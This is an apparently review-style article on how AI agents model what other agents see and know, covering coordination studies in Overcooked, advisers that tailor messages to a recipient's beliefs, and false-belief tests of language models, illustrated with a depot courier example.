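The researchers expected that using the same weights for the player and the opponent would close the gap, because the program could then apply what it learned about itself. Sharing weights didn't help consistently, whether they were trained on both players' situations or only the player's own. The researchers also hid the player's view at random during training so that the program would experience not seeing, much as the infants did with the blindfold. This helped the program track the treats but did not consistently help elsewhere.

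The networks were very simple, and their only feedback was whether the final choice was right. Even the part that formed the player's own beliefs scored only 88% in unfamiliar games, so part of the problem is the ordinary difficulty of getting a network to generalise. Another, simpler explanation is that even a good way of forming beliefs gives the wrong answer when it starts from the wrong evidence.

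Agents can learn to judge what another agent sees if their rewards depend on it. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020), a weaker agent gained 1,000 points for eating food that a dominant agent couldn't see and lost 1,000 for eating food that the dominant agent could see. The weaker agent learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that brought reward. After 20 million steps, the best version ate 93% of the food hidden from the dominant agent and avoided 99% of the food visible to it.

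Identifying what the dominant agent could see was easier than acting on it. When the network only had to classify whether the food was visible to the dominant agent, it learned fastest from a map-like view. A network with that view passed 90% accuracy after four rounds of training, while one that saw the scene from its own position reached only about 83% after twenty. When the agent had to walk to the food, the ranking reversed, and only a design that both saw and moved relative to its own position did well.

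Labash and colleagues also found that, in three of the four designs, a simple statistical readout of the trained network could recover whether the dominant agent saw the food. At least two of these designs still performed poorly, which illustrates the gap between having a theory of mind and applying it.

This test was very simple. Nothing blocked the dominant agent's view, so the direction it faced and the position of the food were enough to determine whether it could see the food. The trained agent also needed long practice at this one task, whereas chimpanzees pass a harder version without training for it. An adviser at the depot might get no practice, because nothing in its work with the decision-maker depends on what someone else can see.

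### Why agents that train together fail with strangers

The most thorough work on narrow experience concerns agents that have to cooperate. Many of them learn by self-play, training with copies of themselves, so the two partners share a way of reasoning as well as a history.

Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, has worked very well in competitive games, where each copy creates new challenges by exploiting the other's weaknesses. In a cooperative game, the copies stop exploring once they find a routine that works, because neither gains by changing it alone. For example, two cooks in a ring-shaped kitchen may settle on always walking clockwise. Either direction works if both cooks follow it, but a cook who has only learned to walk clockwise will get in the way of a partner who walks anticlockwise.

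Micah Carroll and colleagues turned the video game Overcooked into a standard test of this problem. Two agents share a kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it for a joint reward. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately by self-play in each of five kitchens, then paired each agent with the others. They also tried a modified form of training, labelled "varied starts" in the table.

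| Kitchen | Self-play: own partner | Self-play: unfamiliar partner | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Strangers did as well as familiar partners in kitchens with few good ways to work, but their scores fell by 31% to 64% in the other kitchens.

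The agents may have struggled with strangers because they couldn't work out what a stranger was doing, or because strangers put them in unfamiliar situations. The varied starts tested the second explanation. During training, Gessler and colleagues repeatedly let the different agents play together, saved snapshots of those games and used them as starting positions. Each agent still trained only with its own copy, so it never learned alongside a stranger and only got used to the situations that strangers create, such as a plate left on an unusual counter.

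This alone more than doubled the scores with unfamiliar partners in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It removed 87% of the gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the agents had failed mostly because they were in unfamiliar situations, and that the original game is a poor test of coordination. The remaining gap in Coordination Ring is large, so incompatible routines may account for part of it.

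### Varied partners or varied surroundings

One of the two main ways researchers have tried to broaden an agent's experience is to vary its partners. In Fictitious Co-Play, an agent trains with a population of self-play agents, including earlier, less skilled versions of them. According to *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), agents trained this way, without human data, worked well with both new AI partners and people.

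The other is to keep a single partner and vary the surroundings. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, compared the two. They began with a small game in which two agents earn points for standing on opposite target squares. Self-play agents may agree that one always goes up and the other down, and then collide with a partner that has learned the reverse. One group of agents trained by self-play, but with the targets and starting positions in new places each time. In a harder version with two pairs of targets, the average scores with unfamiliar partners, where a higher score is better, were:

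| Training | Original layout | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| One partner, one layout | 0.083 | 0.004 |
| Varied partners, one layout | 0.251 | 0.005 |
| One partner, varied layouts | 0.404 | 0.446 |

The agents trained on varied layouts did better than the other agents even on the original layout, the only one the others had trained on. They needed a memory of the game so far; without it, they never scored above zero in the simpler version. This fits the idea that they were responding to what their partner did rather than following a fixed habit.

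Jha and colleagues then wrote a program that could generate about 10¹⁷ Overcooked kitchens, and trained every type of agent for 3 billion steps. In 100 new kitchens, agents that had trained in a single kitchen scored zero, even if they had trained with varied partners. These scores are weak evidence of how well the agents deal with partners, because the agents couldn't cook in the new kitchens.

The five standard kitchens give a fairer comparison. The varied-kitchen agents still scored higher there with unfamiliar AI partners, even though only the varied-partner agents had trained in those kitchens.

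Eighty people also played with the agents in two of the harder kitchens. They scored higher with varied-kitchen agents than with Fictitious Co-Play agents, but lower than with E3T agents, which had trained in those kitchens with a partner that acted partly at random. But people rated the varied-kitchen agents the most adaptable and least frustrating, and bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents sometimes lost points by going along with a person's poor strategy. An adviser that people find easy to work with could also go along with their poor strategies.

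This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether a narrow shared history is the obstacle. The varied-kitchen agents had only ever worked with themselves, yet they became better at working with strangers when their surroundings varied. So having a single lifelong partner doesn't by itself make an agent inflexible. The greater danger seems to be having a single partner in a single place, where an agent can mistake a local habit for a general rule. An adviser that had followed one decision-maker through many different depots might understand a new courier better than one that had spent the same time in one depot with a series of similar managers.

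Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained agents across many generated kitchens in 2024, but their agents did poorly with new partners in new kitchens. Jha and colleagues point out that some of those kitchens were impossible to solve, which may explain the difference in results. Combining varied kitchens with E3T's partly random partner lowered the score in the standard kitchens from 131 to 28. Agents trained with both learned more slowly and may have needed longer training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two kinds of variety would eventually reinforce each other.

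The unfamiliar partners in these games also differed from the agents in their habits but hardly at all in their knowledge, since both cooks could see the whole kitchen. However, Jha and colleagues ran a version of the target game in which each agent could see only the squares next to it. Agents trained on varied layouts scored 0.74 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.61 for agents trained with varied partners and 0.03 for those trained by ordinary self-play. The advantage of varied layouts over varied partners was much smaller than in the harder game with full visibility.

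### When partners see different things

The courier's problem is that she lacks information, so a better comparison is a game in which one partner knows something the other doesn't. Gessler and colleagues built kitchens where this happens for their new version of Overcooked. In some of them, only one cook can see which dish to make, and the other has to prepare it. The cook who knows can press a button that displays the recipe to both, but pressing it deducts points.

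Self-play agents avoided the penalty by inventing private codes, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In the simplest kitchen of this kind, they scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with strangers, who didn't know the code and often kept delivering the wrong dish. Similarly, an adviser might avoid explaining by telling the courier to "use the old landing", a phrase only the decision-maker understands.

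Varied starts no longer solved the problem, because an agent can't learn a stranger's code just by being placed in unfamiliar situations. They raised the score with strangers only to −17. Fictitious Co-Play reached 46, although its agents scored just 64 with their own partners. Varied starts worked better in a kitchen where the informed cook could show the recipe by starting to cook it. They raised the score with strangers there from 36 to 112, perhaps because putting the right ingredient in the pot means much the same to any cook.

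Different kinds of experience may therefore correct different faults. Varied situations help an agent that struggles outside its usual routine. An agent that leaves out useful information because its partner has always understood without it probably needs partners who don't understand. Gessler and colleagues didn't try training across many different kitchens in these games, so varied surroundings might help with this fault too.

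### When modelling a partner pays

An agent that knows its partner well may have good reason to stop thinking about the partner's perspective. In the study that defined common ground, van der Meulen and colleagues also simulated agents that do this. Two agents play a cooperative card game in which they try to place 98 numbered cards in order on four piles, without talking or seeing each other's hands. Each agent observes how readily its partner plays cards and adjusts how readily it plays its own. It stops adjusting when the partner's behaviour no longer changes and its own adjustments no longer improve the score. It then assumes that they have common ground about how to play.

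When both agents correctly assumed that they shared common ground, they could stop modelling each other and their scores stayed at around 87 to 90, even though every game used a newly shuffled deck. If one agent assumed common ground that didn't exist, play slowly drifted back towards each agent looking after its own cards, and if both did, the decline was rapid. An agent could reverse the drift only by starting to model its partner again.

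The reported statistics imply that cooperative play beat self-centred play by only about 2.6 points. The modelling was also very simple, since the agents tracked a partner's eagerness to play but not its beliefs. Still, the simulation separates two situations that may feel the same to an adviser. The adviser can safely stop checking when dealing with the decision-maker, but if it carries the same confidence over to the courier, its advice may get worse with no signal to start checking again. This last step is an inference, because the simulated agents never switched partners.

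How much an agent gains from theory of mind also depends on how predictable its world is. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) describes a simulated game in which two players each offer to trade coloured chips with a third, who accepts the better offer or neither. The players need particular colours to cross a board to their goals. An agent without theory of mind learns from experience which offers the third player tends to accept, while an agent with theory of mind puts itself in the other players' positions and works out what they would want.

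After 1,000 practice games on the same board with the same goals, agents without theory of mind gained 14.8 points on average from trading. Agents with it gained 16.8 against the same opponent. When the board, chips and goals changed in every game, agents without theory of mind gained nothing, while agents with it gained 22.0 points. There were about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible boards, so the agents without theory of mind almost never saw the same one twice. They never learned what the third player would accept, and kept asking for all of her chips.

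In the unchanging game, when both players making offers could reason about what the other thought of them, their own gains stayed about the same as without theory of mind (14.4 points against 15.0). The third player's gain rose from 21.4 to 28.1 because the two competed to make her better offers. Judging an adviser by its own rewards could miss such a benefit to the person it advises.

The results show that a lack of theory of mind would be hard to notice in a stable world, but not whether an agent would fail to develop it there, because De Weerd and colleagues built it into their agents. An adviser that has always worked with the same decision-maker, couriers and routes could give nearly perfect advice from habit. An experimenter would learn more by changing the routes, bringing in new couriers and varying which of them had heard the news.

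## Programs that model what a recipient knows and adjust their advice

Some programs give advice, unlike the agents in those simulated worlds. They observe someone's actions, estimate what that person wants and knows, and choose a message based on that estimate.

Designers give these programs a separate record of what the recipient knows, so the experiments can't show whether an adviser with a narrow shared history would learn to keep one. They do show how much advice improves when that record is accurate, and what happens when it isn't.

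### From a model of the recipient to a message

Most of the programs follow some version of the same procedure. An adviser at the depot could use it to decide what to tell the courier:

1. List the things she might want and believe, and give each combination a probability.
2. Watch what she does, and raise the probability of the combinations that make her actions likely. This is inverse planning.
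3. List the possible messages, including silence.
4. For each message and each combination, simulate what she would do next and how well it would turn out.
5. Average the results using the probabilities from step 2, and subtract the cost of speaking.
6. Send the best message if it beats silence.

This extends the earlier calculation of a warning's value from one message to a whole list. An egocentric adviser would go wrong at step 4, because its simulated courier would already know about the bridge.

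Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021), in *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, give an example in which a speaker guides a listener around a house. The listener has to cool a bottle of wine. The speaker scores each possible instruction as follows, where κ sets how much the cost of a message matters:

score = chance that the listener takes the right action × e^(−κ × cost of the message)

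The instruction "Walk to the fridge" would make the right action most likely, but the speaker says nothing because it expects the listener to go there anyway. When the listener goes to the microwave instead, the speaker concludes that the listener doesn't understand "cool" and gives the simpler instruction. Zhu, Neubig and Bisk prove that, under certain conditions, the speaker's choices become optimal as its predictions of the listener become accurate. One condition is that the list of possible instructions includes good ones.

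### A teacher that watches first

In *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023) measured how much a teacher gains from modelling its learner. They took the idea from human teaching. In a study they describe, children showed all of a toy's functions to a newcomer, but only some to a learner who had already played with a similar toy.

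The learner is a simulated agent whose goal is to open one of four coloured doors as quickly as possible, and it needs the matching key first. It sees either a 3 × 3 square of cells, a 5 × 5 square or the whole map. The teacher doesn't know which door is the learner's goal or how much the learner can see. It watches the learner in one small room and then has to help it in a new world of nine such rooms.

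To help, the teacher leads the learner along a route past some of the keys and doors. The learner remembers whatever came into view, returns to the start and tries to open its door. The teacher's score is:

usefulness = learner's reward − 0.6 × length of the route / length of the longest route

The reward is close to 1 if the learner opens its door quickly and 0 if it never does.

For every combination of door and eyesight, the teacher works out what such a learner would have seen so far, what it would therefore believe, and how likely it would be to make the move the learner just made. The teacher can see the whole room, but its calculation uses only what the learner could have seen.

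Grislain and colleagues compared teachers with different amounts of knowledge. One knew exactly how learners choose their actions, while another assumed only that learners head efficiently for their goal once they know where it is. The table gives the teachers' average usefulness to learners with the narrowest view and to those who could see everything.

| Teacher | Narrow view, after a full trial | Narrow view, after ten actions | Full view, after a full trial | Full view, after ten actions |
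|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the learner completely | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Infers the learner's state, with an exact model of its behaviour | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Infers the learner's state, with a rough model of its behaviour | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Gives everyone the route that is best on average | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Shows everyone everything | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

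After watching a full trial, both teachers that modelled the learner did far better than those that treated all learners alike, but only when the learner had a narrow view. A learner that could see everything needed little help, so knowing more about it gave the teacher little advantage.

After observing only ten of a learner's actions, the teacher with the rough model did worse than one that gave every learner the same route. In one case, a learner looking for the purple key happened to wander towards the yellow one. The teacher with the rough model inferred that the learner wanted the yellow key and could see the whole room. The teacher with the exact model inferred that a learner who could see the yellow key and wanted it would have taken a different path.

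An adviser that reasons the same way as the courier is like the teacher with the exact model, and it can learn a lot from a few of her actions. An adviser that reasons differently should probably watch her longer before tailoring its advice, and until then give her the message that would help most couriers.

Even an exact model can't always tell learners apart. In a second experiment, a toy had 20 buttons, three of which played music. Some learners knew there were three musical buttons, so a teacher only had to show them those. Others didn't know how many there were and needed to see all 20 buttons. The two kinds of learner sometimes pressed the same buttons, leaving the teacher at best 50% sure which kind it had.

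The teacher loses 0.03 for each button shown, and the learner earns 1 for pressing a musical button. If the teacher shows three buttons, an informed learner earns 1, while an uninformed one presses at random and earns 3/20, or 0.15, on average. If both kinds of learner are equally likely, the expected usefulness is (1 + 0.15) / 2 − 0.09, or about 0.49. Showing all 20 buttons gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the teacher shows three. This is the better choice on average, but uninformed learners do badly. An adviser that keeps its messages short when it is unsure what the courier knows will likewise fail her mainly when she knows least.

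### Advising two people with different goals

*ProToM* (Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an adviser for two people who share a space but want different things. The adviser watches both and suggests ways for one to help the other, so it has to explain one person's needs to the other, much as an adviser at the depot might explain the courier's situation to the decision-maker.

At each step, ProToM keeps several guesses about what each person believes about the world, and replaces any guess that conflicts with what that person can now see. For each guess, it uses inverse planning to estimate the person's goal. It then lists the suggestions that are physically possible and scores each one by the number of steps it would save:

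value = sum over all combinations of goals of (probability × (steps without the suggestion − steps with it))

Suppose Alice is standing next to a tomato, and ProToM estimates an 80% chance that Bob needs one. Passing it to him would save ten steps in total if he needs it and waste five if he doesn't. The expected saving is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5, or 7 steps.

ProToM makes the suggestion only if its value is above a set threshold and Alice would probably act differently without it. It also gives her a reason, such as that Bob seems to be making a tomato dish and can't reach a tomato without her help. ProToM uses its estimates of what people believe to help infer their goals, but not to decide how to word its messages. It assumes that people will follow its suggestions.

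Bortoletto and colleagues tested ProToM in two games. In Doors, Keys and Gems, players collect gems from behind locked doors, and ProToM can suggest unlocking a door for the other player or handing over a key. Both players see the whole board, so neither has a false belief about it. The second game is a version of Overcooked with separate rooms, in which players see only the room they are in. ProToM can suggest passing an ingredient to the other player, or picking up a different one to leave the nearer one for the other player.

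When ProToM advised simulated players, both reached their goals in every game. With the best language models advising, both did so in 95% of games, but the advice saved much less time. Bortoletto and colleagues measured speedup as the length of an unaided game divided by the length of an aided one, minus one. ProToM averaged 0.52 in Doors, Keys and Gems and 1.17 in the kitchen, and it sent fewer than one message per game on average. OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.16 in the first game, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.20 in the second.

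Eighteen people then played the kitchen game in nine pairs. Each pair played two games with ProToM, two with OpenAI's GPT-4o and two without an adviser. Players could ignore any message.

The success rate was 1.00 with ProToM and 0.66 with GPT-4o. The speedup was 0.75 with ProToM and −0.28 with GPT-4o, so games with GPT-4o took roughly 40% longer than games with no adviser. ProToM and GPT-4o sent similar numbers of messages (1.27 and 1.50 per game), but players ignored 10 of GPT-4o's and 5 of ProToM's. Players also rated ProToM higher for helpfulness, the amount and content of its messages, its explanations and its understanding of their goals.

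ProToM had large advantages over an ordinary adviser. It could see every room, so it knew more than either player. Its designers also gave it the rules, the possible goals and a planner for simulating the players. The language models received the same list of suggestions but had to read the state of the kitchen from a picture. Some misjudged where things were, so their poor advice wasn't entirely due to weak theory of mind.

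The language models were also from 2024 and 2025, and much more capable ones have come out since. The human players got GPT-4o, which wasn't the strongest model even then. The researchers chose it partly for its speed, because o3 took about 49 seconds per step. The trial is good evidence that this kind of explicit modelling can produce advice people find useful, but it isn't good evidence that current language models would do worse.

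### Deciding when to speak

ProToM can speak before anything has gone wrong, whereas the robot in *MindHelper* (2026) does not address a false belief until the belief stops someone from continuing their task. In one example, David is wrong about where the apple is, and the robot fetches it from the refrigerator only after he has failed to find it. Waiting avoids needless interruptions, and a short search of a kitchen does little harm. But under the same rule, the courier would ride all the way to the river before getting any help.

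*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that can step in earlier. It compares where things are with where it estimates the person thinks they are. A language model then picks out the mistaken beliefs that matter for the person's current task, and the robot mentions those. An adviser using this rule would tell the courier about the bridge but not about a chair someone had moved at the depot.

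An adviser also has to choose between correcting an action and correcting the belief behind it. Telling the courier to take the ferry would fix today's delivery, but the courier might head for the bridge again tomorrow. In *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built SENSEI, a program that infers people's misconceptions from their behaviour and suggests the smallest correction that will fix them. In a user study, it corrected 90% of participants' misconceptions.

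Sometimes a request reveals that the person making it is mistaken. *BASIS* (2026), a test of AI agents, includes a case in which a user asks to reinstall a software package because an error message says it is missing. The package is already installed, but the program is running in an environment that doesn't include it. A helpful agent would switch environments. Similarly, if the courier rings to ask for the quickest route to the bridge, the adviser should notice that she thinks the bridge is usable and tell her it is down.

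People can also be wrong about what an adviser believes. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) reverses the usual roles by having a person teach a program a rule for sorting cards. If the teacher's choice of cards suggests they have misjudged what the program has learned, the program corrects them, but only when the expected benefit is above a threshold. At the depot, an adviser that models what the courier thinks it believes would predict that she will take silence as confirmation of the plan.

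### Using words the listener understands

Information doesn't help a recipient who can't understand it. In *Speaking the Language of Your Listener*, Takmaz, Brandizzi and colleagues (2023) trained a speaker model to describe one of six photographs so that a listener model could pick it out. The speaker had learned about five subjects (food, appliances, vehicles, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes), but each listener had learned about only one.

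Before speaking, the speaker could test its description on a simulated listener. If the simulated listener chose the wrong photograph, the speaker adjusted its internal state and tried again. In one version, the simulated listener had the same knowledge as the speaker, and in another it had only the limited knowledge of the actual listener. The table shows how often the actual listener chose correctly.

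| Simulated listener | Photographs from the listener's own subject | Photographs from other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 19.1% |
| Knows what the speaker knows | 65.1% | 19.1% |
| Knows what the actual listener knows | 71.8% | 26.7% |

Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. Simulating a listener like itself helped the speaker considerably when the listener knew the subject, but made no difference when the listener didn't. One would expect this from an adviser that checks its messages by testing whether it would understand them itself.

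Simulating the right listener helped the speaker describe subjects the listener didn't know, but three out of four descriptions still failed. For a photograph of a pink food truck, the speaker used "pink donuts" for a listener that knew only about food. Other descriptions were barely English, and might have meant something to the artificial listener but nothing to a person. The researchers also made the task easier by telling the speaker which type of listener it was addressing, and the speaker had already learned how each type responds.

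In *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games* (Corona, Alaniz and Akata, 2019), a speaker program names one feature of a picture, and a listener uses that feature to choose between two pictures. Listeners differ in which features they understand, and the speaker has to learn what each one understands only from whether it chooses correctly. With a listener that was poor at telling colours apart, the speaker began by describing birds by their colours. By the tenth game it used colour less often, and by the hundredth it nearly always mentioned shapes or patterns instead.

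Speakers that chose their early descriptions well needed at most about 20 games to identify the features a listener didn't understand. Speakers that chose at random took at least five times as long. A speaker with no memory of earlier games didn't improve.

Both agents normally used the same system to recognise what was in a picture. When Corona and colleagues gave them different systems, the speaker's performance dropped sharply but stayed above chance. The pictures and words were the same, but the two agents no longer detected the same features in the pictures. An AI adviser and a person may have this difficulty even after years in the same place.

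### Useful advice with no model of the recipient

Advice can also work well without this tailoring. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, studied how players of unfamiliar video games learn from people who have already played them. The games consist of moving coloured squares, and players have to discover which squares are dangerous and how to win. After each game, players wrote advice for someone who had never played it.

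The experiment had 120 participants in three groups of 40. One group learned only by playing, one also received advice from an earlier human player, and one received advice from a program that had played the game. Human advice reduced the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25. Programs that received human advice also improved, from 2.5 attempts to 1.25. People learned about as well from the program's advice as from other people's.

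The program writes its advice by taking its best theory of the game's rules and having a language model turn that theory into a message. It has no information about the individual who will read it. The reader does the perspective-taking instead. A program that receives advice considers many possible sets of rules, and scores each one:

probability of the rules ∝ initial probability × fit with experience × chance that someone who believed these rules would write this message

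Suppose the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that yellow squares are deadly, and then reads "avoid yellow". If someone who believed yellow was deadly would be 30 times as likely to write this as someone who didn't, the odds rise from 1:4 to 30:4, a probability of about 88%.

Colas and colleagues simplify the problem by having the reader assume that the writer's beliefs about the game are correct, so a mistaken message can mislead the reader. About 11% of the messages people wrote contained errors. In one game, a person and a program that had each read a false warning about green blocks avoided the blocks completely for the first three rounds, while other players touched them about five times on average.

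Untailored advice worked because all the readers were newcomers and nearly everything the writer had learned was new to them. Longer messages helped more and took little effort to read. By contrast, the routes shown by the teacher that showed everyone everything took a lot of effort, and its learners needed different things. Advice helped least in games that depended on quick reactions, which players can only develop through practice.

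The writers did know that their readers had never played the game. That may be enough for many purposes. An adviser at the depot could write every message for someone who wasn't there at noon, and the courier would understand it even if the adviser hadn't worked out what she in particular knows. The approach would fail if the courier had so many messages to read that she skipped the one about the bridge.

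### Advisers that see what the recipient sees

In most of these experiments, the adviser knew something important that the recipient didn't, unlike an adviser that shares the decision-maker's history.

| Study | What both parties had | What only the adviser had | What the adviser worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grislain and colleagues | The rules of the world | The positions of keys and doors | The learner's goal and eyesight |
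| Bortoletto and colleagues, kitchen game | The rules of the game | A view of every room | Each player's goal and beliefs |
| Takmaz and colleagues | The six photographs | The target, and knowledge of four more subjects | How each type of listener responds, learned in advance |
| Corona and colleagues | The two pictures | The target | Which features the listener understands |
| Colas and colleagues | A common language | Experience of the game | Nothing about the individual reader |

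De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, come closer to a shared history. Their adviser sees the same problem as the recipient, but doesn't know what the recipient wants or what biases affect their decisions. In one test, a simulated tourist plans a day out from 100 sights. The adviser suggests one change at a time. The tourist thinks of a change first, and then switches to the adviser's with a probability that depends on how much better it seems:

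chance of switching = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gain))

The gain is the improvement as the tourist sees it, and β sets how reliably the tourist picks the better option. If the two changes seem equally good, the tourist has a 50% chance of picking either one.

About half the tourists had an anchoring bias and refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Such a tourist might ignore a distant museum they would love, and an adviser unaware of the bias could wrongly conclude that they dislike museums. An adviser that allowed for the bias could suggest the museum again once the route passed nearby. After 11 exchanges, an adviser that inferred whether a tourist had the bias did better than advisers that assumed everyone or nobody had it.

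In a second test, simulated managers decided how much of three products to make each day, and tended to overestimate or underestimate demand. They earned 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with advice. Programs that inferred a manager's goals by watching and then took over earned 165.6 at best. De Peuter and Kaski point out that a recipient can reject bad advice, but nobody corrects a program that has taken over. Recipients are less likely to reject bad advice if they trust the adviser too much, as the players who avoided the green blocks did.

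An adviser can't distinguish a person's goals from their biases by behaviour alone, so De Peuter and Kaski specified which kinds of bias it should look for. The simulated recipients also made decisions the way the adviser assumed they would, which real people may not do.

The adviser in Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), *More Than Irrational*, receives the same observations as the recipient, so of these programs it comes closest to an adviser with a shared history. Their beliefs still diverge because the recipient forgets.

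The recipient is a simulated user in a T-shaped maze. It has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, walk up a corridor and turn towards the matching object. At every step, each remembered glimpse of the object has a fixed chance of disappearing. If that chance is 40%, a single glimpse has a 0.6⁵, or 8%, chance of lasting five steps. Users with this rate of forgetting learned to look for longer before setting off. Those with a rate of 70% went back to check, and those that forgot everything at once guessed without looking.

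The adviser program has access to what the user has seen but not to how fast the user forgets. It simulates many possible memories and gives more weight to those that best explain the user's movements. By step 45, its average error in estimating the rate of forgetting had fallen by 90%. The program can then stay silent, remind the user of what they saw or, for a larger penalty, tell them which way to go.

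The adviser learned to leave users with good memories alone and to give more reminders and directions to moderately forgetful ones. It relied more on directions for users with the worst memories, who would forget a reminder immediately. It tended to speak just before the user had to turn.

This adviser had privileged information about where the goal was, and its users forgot exactly as it assumed and always believed its reminders. Still, the experiment shows that an adviser can't safely assume that someone shares its beliefs, even if that person has seen everything it has. At the depot, the decision-maker saw the courier leave before the bridge fell, but may have forgotten this by four o'clock. An adviser with a perfect memory could easily fail to mention it. To serve both people, an adviser would have to model what the decision-maker needs to be reminded of and what the courier never saw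 and needs to be told.

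## Tests of language models

The programs that tailor their advice keep a separate record of what the recipient knows because their designers built one in. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, comes without one. Developers train it to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. It receives information about a situation as one stretch of text that mixes facts everybody knows with facts only some people know.

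If the adviser at the depot were a language model, that text might be the day's log, which records that the courier left at eleven and the bridge collapsed at noon. To predict whether the parcel will arrive, the model has to work out which of the logged events the courier could have seen, and adjust its advice accordingly.

### The early dispute

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the argument that began in 2023 over whether language models can reason about other agents' perspectives at all. Michal Kosinski tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on forty false-belief stories, and it solved about as many as six-year-old children do. A research assistant unaware of the hypothesis had written new stories for the test so that the model couldn't have memorised them. Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such stories could make models fail. In one classic story, someone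 finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes there is chocolate inside. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the older GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the person would see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues later found that many of these errors came from the model misunderstanding the physical world. Many went away when they stated explicitly that people can see into a transparent bag.

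According to Pi and colleagues' result, the fault lies in the access rule, which determines what evidence a person gets, rather than in the reasoning from evidence to belief. A model with this fault might correctly infer that people who miss an event don't know about it, but fail to infer that the courier's route took her out of sight of the river.

Melanie Sclar and colleagues wrote a program called ExploreToM that generates stories in which characters enter and leave rooms, move things and tell each other news. When the program searched for the stories that were hardest for models, accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, according to *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026).

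### Stating a belief and using it

An adviser needs to apply theory of mind, and being able to state what someone believes doesn't guarantee that ability. *SimpleToM* (2024) reported that some models correctly inferred what a character knew but failed to use that inference when predicting what the character would do.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of whether newer models have closed this gap. The test reverses the usual ExploreToM task, in which a model reads a story and answers questions about what the characters believe. Instead, the model receives a list of beliefs and has to bring them about by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, to make Sally wrong about where the marble is, the model must let her see it in the basket, send her out, and only then move the marble.

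Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a story that produced the same beliefs and had to answer every question about those beliefs correctly. The percentages below are calculated from the reported counts for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
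| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

The four stronger models answered the questions about equally well, but only GPT-5 acted as well as it answered. Someone choosing an adviser by its answers would have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered best but was the worst of the four at acting.

GPT-5's two scores are also surprisingly weakly related. It failed to bring about the beliefs in 18% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly, and in 27% of those whose questions it had answered incorrectly. It completed 74 tasks after failing the question version. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that models may find a task easier when it asks for actions because developers increasingly train them to act.

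Forty people recruited online passed two simple tasks to show that they understood the game, then did the same tasks as the models by dragging pictures around a screen. GPT-5 was the only model that beat them. The story's setting, such as a hospital or a hotel, affected the models more than it affected people, which suggests that the models' skill is less general. The exceptions were the two weakest models, which failed nearly everything.

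These characters acted only when the model moved them, and they always obeyed. The list of goals also specified exactly whose beliefs mattered. An adviser at the depot does not have the advantage of such control or such a list.

### When nobody mentions beliefs

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed both advantages. Its agents work together in a simulated house, where each has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. Their goal is physical, such as getting an object onto the right table. One agent may know which table is right while only another can reach it. The first agent has no instruction to share what it knows.

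The researchers first ran every task with all the private information revealed to everyone, and kept only those that the agents could complete under those conditions. A failure in the real test was therefore unlikely to come from an inability to find the table or pick things up. At the end of each run, they also asked the agents about each other's knowledge. They tested seven models on a standard set and a hard set, three times per task. Four had complete results:

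| Model | Standard: completed task | Standard: answered belief questions | Hard: completed task | Hard: answered belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39% | 28% | 7% | 63% |
| Gemini Flash | 43% | 28% | 4% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 18% | 3% | 44% |
| o3 | 13% | 34% | 5% | 53% |

On the hard set, no model completed any task in all three runs. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but can't reliably use it.

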